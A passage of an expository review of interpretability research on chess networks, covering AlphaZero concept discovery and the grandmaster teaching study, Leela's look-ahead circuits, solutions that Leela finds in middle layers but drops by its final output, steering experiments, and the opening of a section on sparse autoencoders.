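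As written, a list of zeros satisfies every inequality, so a working version needs an extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and a layer has only two activations, A and B. In the preferred line, A is higher by 2 after both the first and second moves, while B is higher by 1 after the first move but lower by 1 after the second. The best solution gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of zero, because any weight on B would widen the gap after one move and narrow it after the other.

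Many directions are compatible with a single pair of lines, so the researchers added inferior lines that branch off after one or more moves of the preferred line. Each of these contributes its own inequalities. But a search from one position yields perhaps a few dozen inequalities, while layer 19 of the network has 16,384 activations. With so many weights to adjust, some direction will nearly always satisfy all the inequalities, whether or not it corresponds to anything AlphaZero uses. Finding a direction is therefore hardly evidence of a concept, and the case for the new concepts depends on what happened to the candidates afterwards.

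Schut and colleagues searched layer 19, the last in the network's main body, and layer 23, in the policy head. They chose these layers by feeding in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games, then counting the independent directions in which the activations varied. Layer 19 had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, and layer 23 had 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take these differences as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. The counts for the raw boards were nearly equal (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so AlphaZero's positions were not simply more varied in where the pieces stood. But this is a crude measure of variety, and AlphaZero's games could contain stranger relations between pieces without containing more knowledge.

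### What a weaker network can learn

Many of the candidate directions applied only to the position they came from. To remove these, the researchers tested whether each direction could help another player improve. For each one, they collected "prototypes", other positions where the direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They split these at random into a teaching set and a test set.

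The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers took the latest snapshot that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions, so that the student could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on the teaching positions, then counted how often it chose the same move in the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. (The article attaches that figure to the choice of student, so it is unclear how many concepts failed because the student couldn't learn them and how many because no suitable student existed.)

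A weak student will learn something from any good moves, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. Prototypes worked much better for the concepts they report. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero needed another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

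Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. So part of what the prototypes teach is useful beyond a single concept. This matters for the human study, which had no such comparison.

### What human games leave out

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took the main directions of variation in the activations from human games, and combined the first $k$ of them to approximate the concept's direction $v$ as closely as possible. They did the same with AlphaZero's games and subtracted one error from the other:

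$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

The $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and the $u_i^a$ are those from AlphaZero's games. A positive result means that the AlphaZero directions describe the concept better than the human ones. A concept passed only if the result was positive for every $k$ tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. So out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

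The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. Every candidate came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so those games would probably describe it better than human games would, even if every master knew the idea. It is therefore not surprising that nearly three quarters passed. The human data also contains only positions that grandmasters reached, so an idea they know well but usually reject would hardly show up.

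In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also amplified a concept by adding its direction to the network's activations, which changed how the network played. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but they ran the check on labelled human themes, not on the new concepts. It supports the general method of finding directions by contrast. A useful test for a new concept would be to remove its direction and see whether AlphaZero plays the natural move instead of the surprising one.

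### Four champions and 103 puzzles

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave as the four grandmasters who took part. Each has held a world title in classical chess, women's classical chess or blitz. Kramnik, at least, already knew AlphaZero's style from his work on the earlier study.

In the first phase, each grandmaster chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines from its search. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player evidently counts the first set twice. Each player got different concepts because the researchers could not know in advance which ones people could learn, and preferred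 to try more of them.

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's second score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. The journal's table lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6%, which fits the preprint's score. Either way, that player solved one more puzzle the second time. The four players together solved 11 more, five of them by the first player. That player had solved none at first and couldn't do worse, so some of the player's gain may be due to an unlucky first set.

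Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The journal article reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches a total gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, but the standard error looks much too small. The most even set of gains that fits the counts and the total is five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one, three unchanged and two down by one, and even this set would have a standard error of 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors rather than seven, which would still pass the usual test of significance. In a cruder test, based only on the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight up and two down would occur by chance about one time in nine.

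The players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so chance differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the study had no control group, so the counts can't show why the players improved.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the players learned what sort of answer to expect. The selection procedure favours positions where a weaker network goes wrong, so the natural move is usually not the solution. Between them, the grandmasters missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles and then saw what AlphaZero had played. This could have taught them to distrust the obvious move and look again at slow, odd-looking ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway and should be harder to prime than weaker ones. That may be so, but the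 number of puzzles these players missed suggests they still had room to learn what to expect.

A control group would have seen solutions to equally surprising AlphaZero positions unrelated to the tested concepts. The researchers made a similar comparison for the student networks, but four world-class players are too few to divide into groups. Instead, each player could have solved a few puzzles from another player's concepts before and after the teaching. If scores on those puzzles had risen as much as scores on the taught concepts, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts. The researchers have published the puzzles, so others could still try this with ordinary grandmasters.

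### Bishop to g5

In one of the published puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 and, after Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, retreats it to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move in both cases, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The position of Black's h-pawn matters if Black now castles. White exchanges knights with 11.Nxd4 exd4 and wins a pawn with 12.Qxd4. Black replies 12...Ng4, which opens the g7 bishop's attack on the white queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with the h-pawn. Black's bishop then captures the queen on d4, and White recaptures with 14.Bxd4. White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine points for seven by the usual count. If Black's pawn is on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but if the pawn is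 on h7, White is lost.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, but they see novelty in how AlphaZero combines it with a long-term queen sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* is sceptical, arguing that humans often know the concept but miss a critical move in the variations or find it hard to weigh one idea against another. On this view, the grandmaster missed 9.Bg5 because humans calculate less well than AlphaZero. The post also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, and that advance is weaker once Black has a pawn on h6.

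A player could miss 9.Bg5 through a failure of search, by never reaching the position after 14.Bxd4, or through a failure of evaluation, by reaching it and misjudging it. Both failures get the same score. One could separate them by showing players that position twice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and asking who stands better. If grandmasters get both right at a glance, they could already evaluate the position and missed 9.Bg5 only because their search didn't reach it.

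It is also hard to say what the concept is. In another puzzle for the same direction, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's king on b1. The researchers describe the common idea as using tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but that description would fit a large share of all good moves. They also compared the direction with those for human concepts and found links to White's space and to recapturing, which narrows it down only a little. They concede that the common element may not be clear to a reader. The grandmaster who worked on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, which suggests that something was learnable, though two puzzles are weak evidence.

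### Concepts without names

The researchers taught by example because their method finds concepts without describing them. They wrote their summaries afterward, trying to put the examples into words, and they warn that any description will make a concept sound like ideas people already have. Chess trainers also teach with puzzles, but they normally name the theme, whereas these grandmasters had to notice for themselves which puzzles shared a theme.

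A human player can thus learn something from a network's activations without a verbal description of it. The drawback is that nobody can check from a description whether the player learned the same concept the direction encodes. A player who has learned it should be able to sort a mixed set of new puzzles by concept, even without a name for it. Sorting would test for the concept more directly than finding the best move does, since a strong player can find a move for several reasons.

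Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. De Groot's expert did much the same with the winning capture in position A. The score doesn't distinguish these players from ones who never saw the move. If a player mentioned the move but rejected it before the teaching, the idea can't have been entirely unfamiliar, and if this happened afterwards, the player may have learned the idea without learning to trust it. In both cases the comments reveal knowledge that the chosen move doesn't, whereas the usual worry is that players' reports leave out knowledge that their moves reveal.

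The researchers could also have scored these comments by counting how often each player named AlphaZero's move before and after teaching. If teaching mainly led players to name such moves more often, they had learned to consider them. Their evaluation had changed if they had named the moves all along and only began to choose them after teaching. Outsiders can't make this count because the researchers withhold individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

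### Later work

None of the later papers repeats the grandmaster study with a control group. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that the study covered only standard chess, so it is unknown whether the new concepts would hold when the back rank is shuffled. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses the contrast between good and inferior lines to train a dictionary of features. A short forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the method with eliciting latent knowledge. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had used contrasting pairs to find directions in language models that correlate with truth, and Burns has argued that such unsupervised methods should work on superhuman systems too. Chess makes this easier in one respect, because AlphaZero's search already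 ranks the two lines in each pair.

Been Kim, who worked on the grandmaster study, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues that people need new words for machine concepts, much as chess players needed "fork" and "pin" to talk to one another. A new word would also remind researchers that a machine's version of a concept may differ from the human one. The paper says that AlphaZero's concepts were alien but that the grandmasters successfully learned them. This claim is stronger than the one in the journal article on the study, which calls its result a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

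Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine, but do not test, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model that teaches by conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and design suitable puzzles. The language side is no longer far-fetched, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their moves in English.

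An explanation of this kind would be a report by the network and would have the same problems as people's reports. It might help a player find better moves without describing what made the network choose them. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if a model is deceptive, and suggest questioning a model while changing its activations. For AlphaZero's concepts, the amplification check could serve this purpose. If the network's explanation for playing 9.Bg5 is "super_chess_37", weakening that direction should make it less likely to play the move.

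Players can also learn from engines without anyone extracting a concept. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. They used an engine to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another, and summarized this for each position in a single number they call tension. Tension in human games has been higher since 2016, when AlphaGo beat a top professional, and is close to that of a strong engine playing itself. This suggests professionals have learned to leave more of the board unresolved.

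The title claims more than such a comparison can show. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, although it rose most sharply after that victory. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that earlier Go programs may have started the change, but anything else that altered professional play in those years could also have started it. The professionals also didn't copy the engines in every way, since they now play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to, whereas the mixed group of engines in the study played farther from it.

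## Leela's look-ahead and the solutions it does not play

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero and found signs that its network takes account of a single capture or a mate in one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero to find out whether a network can represent a longer line of play within a single pass, without external search. A Lichess bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, has reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600.

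The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every square, a head computes 64 weights for how much information it takes from each square on the board, so one head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per position. After the last layer, the policy head rates each move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

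"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning move, and keeps about 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller network finds hard. It counts each side's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second. In its main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4 on the third move.

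### Patching, cutting and probing

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. They made a "corrupted" copy of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving one piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but hardly affected the small network. Such changes should affect a player that looks ahead much more than one that relies on simple cues. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations of one square in one layer from the corrupted run into the normal one, and recorded how much support the winning move lost.

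They measured support in log-odds, which for a move with probability $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Jenner and colleagues found that patching mattered most on the altered square in the early layers and on the first move's landing square in the late layers. In between, the third move's landing square became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

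Information about h4 must reach g6 before it can affect the first move. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to carry much of it. Jenner and colleagues set to zero just one of the about 1.5 million attention weights that the network computes for each position. This weight, in L12H12, lets the first move's landing square take information from the third move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing it reduced the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

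They also found heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In the example, a rook head could pass on what a rook would attack from h4. They blocked the third move's landing square from sending information through the heads for the piece that moves there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's landing square $t_3$, given the first move's landing square $t_1$:

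$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ holds the activations of square $y$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ come from training the probe, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe compares two squares the way an attention head does. On activations after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes of an untrained network.

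This is better evidence than the AlphaZero study had, because two of the three methods are interventions. But it comes from a rather special set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original Lichess puzzles. In the other 17% of the puzzles studied, most effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines.

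### Seven moves ahead, and two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on longer lines and found that the results depend heavily on which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had recaptured on both earlier turns, but hardly any when that move captured the piece that had just moved. The seventh move, the player's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

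In some lines, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. Leela therefore seems to use the same mechanism at different depths instead of a separate one for each. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in mate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't.

The results for the opponent's replies are harder to interpret. Probes predicted the replies well, but patching the squares where the replies land had no strong effect unless the player also moved to those squares. Either the network represents the replies without using them much, or it uses them in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

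To look for more than one line, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move has a clear continuation. Only about 600 qualified. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the network seems to represent both lines at once. This doesn't show that it compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one of two leading moves will tend to raise the other's. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each.

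Cruz concedes that the network may be doing sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning. A forum post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term and disputes that Jenner and colleagues found an algorithm or a form of reasoning.

The smothered mate shows why this is hard to settle. A master who recognises it sees which squares the pieces will reach several moves later, without calculating each move. If a network stored such patterns, patching one of those squares would disturb the recognition, and a probe could read the later moves from the recognised pattern. One head serves several depths, which suggests something more general than a stock of separate patterns, but this evidence isn't decisive. The question matters less for what Leela knows about a position, since on either account the network represents where a later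 move will land and uses this information to choose the first move.

### Reading a move from each layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves. In 2025, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek posted *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (revised in 2026), which applies the same tests to puzzles that the same network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues first needed to know which move the network ranks highest before its last layer.

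Each layer has an attention step, in which the squares exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Both steps add an adjustment to the current activations $h$ and rescale the result:

$$h' = \text{LN}\big(\alpha h + \text{Att}(h)\big), \qquad h'' = \text{LN}\big(\alpha h' + \text{FF}(h')\big)$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings the numbers for each square to a standard average and spread, and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. To read a move from layer 8, Sandmann and colleagues set the adjustments Att and FF to zero in layers 9 to 14, keep the rescaling, and pass the result to the usual policy head. This gives the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. The method adapts the "logit lens", a technique for language models.

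Other researchers train a decoder for each layer, but these decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between layers. The method used here needs no training, but a middle layer may hold information in a form the policy head can't use, so the absence of a good move from a layer's policy is weak evidence of what the layer contains.

The moves read out from Leela's intermediate layers make sense. Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from all layers play each other, and playing strength rose with depth, slowly in the middle layers and then sharply from about layer 11. The policies' move rankings had little in common with the final ranking until the last few layers, so the network keeps re-ranking the moves rather than settling on one early and growing more confident in it.

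### A mate found and lost

In some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten", the winning move has the highest probability at an earlier layer but not in the final output. In their main example, Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver mate on the next move. The table shows the probability of the queen capture and two other moves at several layers, along with the tournament rating of each layer's policy.

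| | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (mates) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 23.6% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Rating of the layer's policy | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The network ends up retreating its queen to c8, after which Stockfish puts Black nearly five pawns behind.

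An early layer can rank the winning move first without having solved the puzzle. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, so the mating move leads mainly because it is a capture. In layer 12, however, the other captures almost disappear and the mating move rises from 60% to 88%. This is the same layer where L12H12 passes on information about the third move.

For their main tests, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept those whose winning first move ranked first in some layer but not in the output. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played. They found 8,648 such positions, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters. In a less selective set of 10,000 puzzles, the network failed on about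 1,140, and the paper's figures imply that about 450 of these were forgotten.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. The network instead chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, like the example.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

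Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether Leela looks ahead in them, and the results followed the same pattern as for solved puzzles. The third move's landing square had unusually large effects in the middle and later layers. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles in the patching test. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes of an untrained network also did worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones, so at least part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves rather than from weaker look-ahead.

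Cutting the single weight in L12H12 reduced the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In the example it reduced the move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This looks like a small change, since the network wasn't going to play the move anyway. In log-odds, the starting value is

$$\ln\frac{0.058}{0.942} = -2.79$$

and the value after the cut is

$$\ln\frac{0.010}{0.990} = -4.60$$

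The difference is 1.81, or 1.79 with unrounded probabilities. The odds of the winning move were about 1 to 16 before the cut and a sixth of that afterwards. The same proportional fall in odds would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 14%. So most of the support the mating move still had in the final output depended on information about the next move.

This test shows that look-ahead still supports the move at the end, but the move might have ranked first in earlier layers for another reason, such as a bias towards captures. Sandmann and colleagues checked this on the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Cutting the weight removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other weights in the head and 5.8% when they cut only the strongest of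 the others. Cutting both the original weight and the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the share to 44.4%.

These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. They are still the best evidence that look-ahead produced some of the forgotten solutions, but they don't show how many of the 8,648 it produced.

### What the value output shows

Sandmann and colleagues report that the network's value output rates the winning move higher than the chosen one in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. To get these values, the researchers play each move on the board and run the network on the resulting position. The comparison therefore involves three positions, the original and the two that follow from it, so it does not show that one part of the network computes the answer in the original position while another part does not use it.

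For the puzzle positions, the value output gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6%, with 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the winning move, the average winning chance rises to 75.6%. In the example, it is 1.4% before the queen takes on f1 and 99.8% afterwards. The network therefore misjudges the puzzle position as well as choosing the wrong move, but it can recognise the win one move later.

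The network's policy and value outputs are consistent. The value of a position should roughly equal the average value of the positions that follow it, weighted by the probability of each move. In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the winning move a probability of 16.9% on average, and the weighted chance of winning after that move is 75.7%. The winning move therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected chance of winning. All other moves together add about 10 points, for a total of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly. So more than half of the small winning chance comes from a move the network doesn't play. Someone who read only the value output would see a poor position and have no reason to suspect a forced mate.

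### Late layers and safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the attention step of the final layer, so the last feed-forward step must remove it. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers have learned a general preference for safe play. In most games a quiet move is better than giving up the queen, so the preference would do harm only in the rare positions where the sacrifice works.

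They tested this with the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, but they did not probe for them as McGrath and colleagues had. They measured how much each layer's preferred moves would change a term. For a term $c$ and a position $s$, with $s_m$ the position after move $m$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer's policy gives to the move. Suppose a sacrifice would lower the player's king safety by 0.20 pawns and a quiet move would raise it by 0.10. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of 0.7 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × 0.10 = −0.11. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, its preference is +0.04, a shift towards safety.

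On 10,000 positions from computer games, the policies from the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the policies put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attack. This fits the proposed explanation, but it also fits many others, since a stronger policy differs from a weaker one in many ways.

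### Steering against safety

To test the cause directly, Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play. For each Stockfish term, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the final policy's preference for it, and averaged this over positions from ordinary games. The result is a direction $v$ of 768 numbers, scaled to length one. They then changed the activations of every square in the layer to

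$$h_{\text{new}} = h + k\,\bar{n}\,v$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the layer's activations and $k$ sets the strength of the push.

The most effective setting was at layer 13, with $k = -0.5$ and the term for the opponent's threats, which made the network give less weight to reducing those threats. When the researchers chose the strength on one half of the 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the strength fixed, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that were also in the first set. Random directions did much worse under the same procedure.

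This is good evidence that steering the network away from safe play brings back most of the lost solutions, but weaker evidence that a preference for safety removed them. In nearly all forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Anything that made the network more likely to play such moves would help it solve more of these puzzles, whatever had caused it to lose the solutions. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

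To address this objection, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each Stockfish term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates, and compared this with how well steering with the term worked. The two were moderately correlated (0.37 and 0.45). But steering with three of the four safety-related terms worked clearly better than this relation predicts. Steering with the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted, which fits a little poorly with a theory about safe play.

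Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the winning move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 apparently did little to strengthen the solution before the final layer, but made that layer less likely to remove it.

Another useful test would be to steer the network in positions where a tempting sacrifice fails and a quiet move is best. If steering produced many unsound sacrifices there, that would suggest it makes the network more aggressive in general, which happens to suit puzzles.

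### The training target

The network's answer might also have matched its training target. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to imitate a tree search and gets no reward for solving puzzles. If the search spent most of its visits on the quiet move, the final layer would be imitating it correctly by favoring that move.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy strongly towards the solution. These positions probably never came up in training, so the late layers seem to have learned a tendency from other positions that doesn't suit these.

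Measured by the training loss, layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final layer in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of the solved ones. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles, since a forgotten puzzle is by definition one where the final output is wrong. The final layer is very useful overall, and removing it lowers the policy's tournament rating by about 600 points.

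When Leela plays as a full engine, search corrects most of these errors. The table shows how often the engine plays the winning move in forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it may search and which layer supplies the policy.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
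| Policy from layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it tries the winning move and evaluates the resulting position, where the value output is usually right. If the policy gives that move a low probability, the search still tries it, but later.

### How far the explanation reaches

It is better established that the network loses solutions than why it does. Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, including smaller and shallower ones, but they ran the interventions on only one, the same network that Jenner and colleagues and Cruz had used. Other networks might lose solutions for different reasons.

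The account of safe play also relies on Stockfish's terms as stand-ins for whatever the network computes. Each term scores a position after a single move, so it can't distinguish a reckless sacrifice from one that forces mate. Pálsson and Björnsson's results on king safety suggest that a strong network may evaluate danger quite differently from a hand-written formula. The steering directions can work without matching a concept inside Leela, and nobody has yet shown how the last feed-forward step computes or applies the preference.

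Leela's mistake is roughly the reverse of the one in the eye-tracking studies, where players could not stop focusing on a familiar first solution. It is closer to the mistake of de Groot's expert, who kept returning to the winning capture but played another move. The comparison is limited because the expert calculated over many minutes, while Leela's layers run in a single pass.

Still, researchers can show in the network what they could only guess about the expert. In at least a few hundred of the forgotten puzzles, the activations contained information about the winning line, and removing that information displaced the winning move from first place at layer 13. The knowledge affected the network's computation, but the network still output a different move. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a player lacks the relevant knowledge, and finding that knowledge in a player isn't enough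 to predict the move.

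## Breaking Leela and Maia into separate features

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* traced Leela's forgotten puzzles by looking for a move and squares that were known beforehand. A probe also needs someone to define a concept first. Neither method can show whether a network's knowledge consists of separate units, or what those units are.

A single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer, usually responds to several unrelated things, so neurons can't simply be treated as the separate features. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction, or particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

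### How a sparse dictionary is trained

A sparse dictionary tries to recover these directions. The basic kind, a sparse autoencoder, takes a layer's activations $x$ and rebuilds them from a few active features:

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

The first step scores every feature, keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

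Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If $K$, the limit on active features, is 1, only the third feature can rebuild them exactly. $K$ therefore helps determine how the dictionary breaks up the activations.

Researchers don't choose in advance what the dictionary's features will represent. They work this out afterwards, usually from the positions that activate each feature most. McGrath and colleagues interpreted the unnamed patterns in AlphaZero's activations in a similar way. Researchers do choose how many features the dictionary has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, distinguishes this number from the unknown number of features in the network.

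Board games make it easier to judge a dictionary, because a good one should recover simple facts about the position, such as "there is a knight on f3". Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained dictionaries on networks that had learned from written records of chess and Othello games, and scored the dictionaries by how well they recovered such facts.

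### Leela's features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to BT4, a larger Leela network than the one in the look-ahead studies. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles from Lichess.

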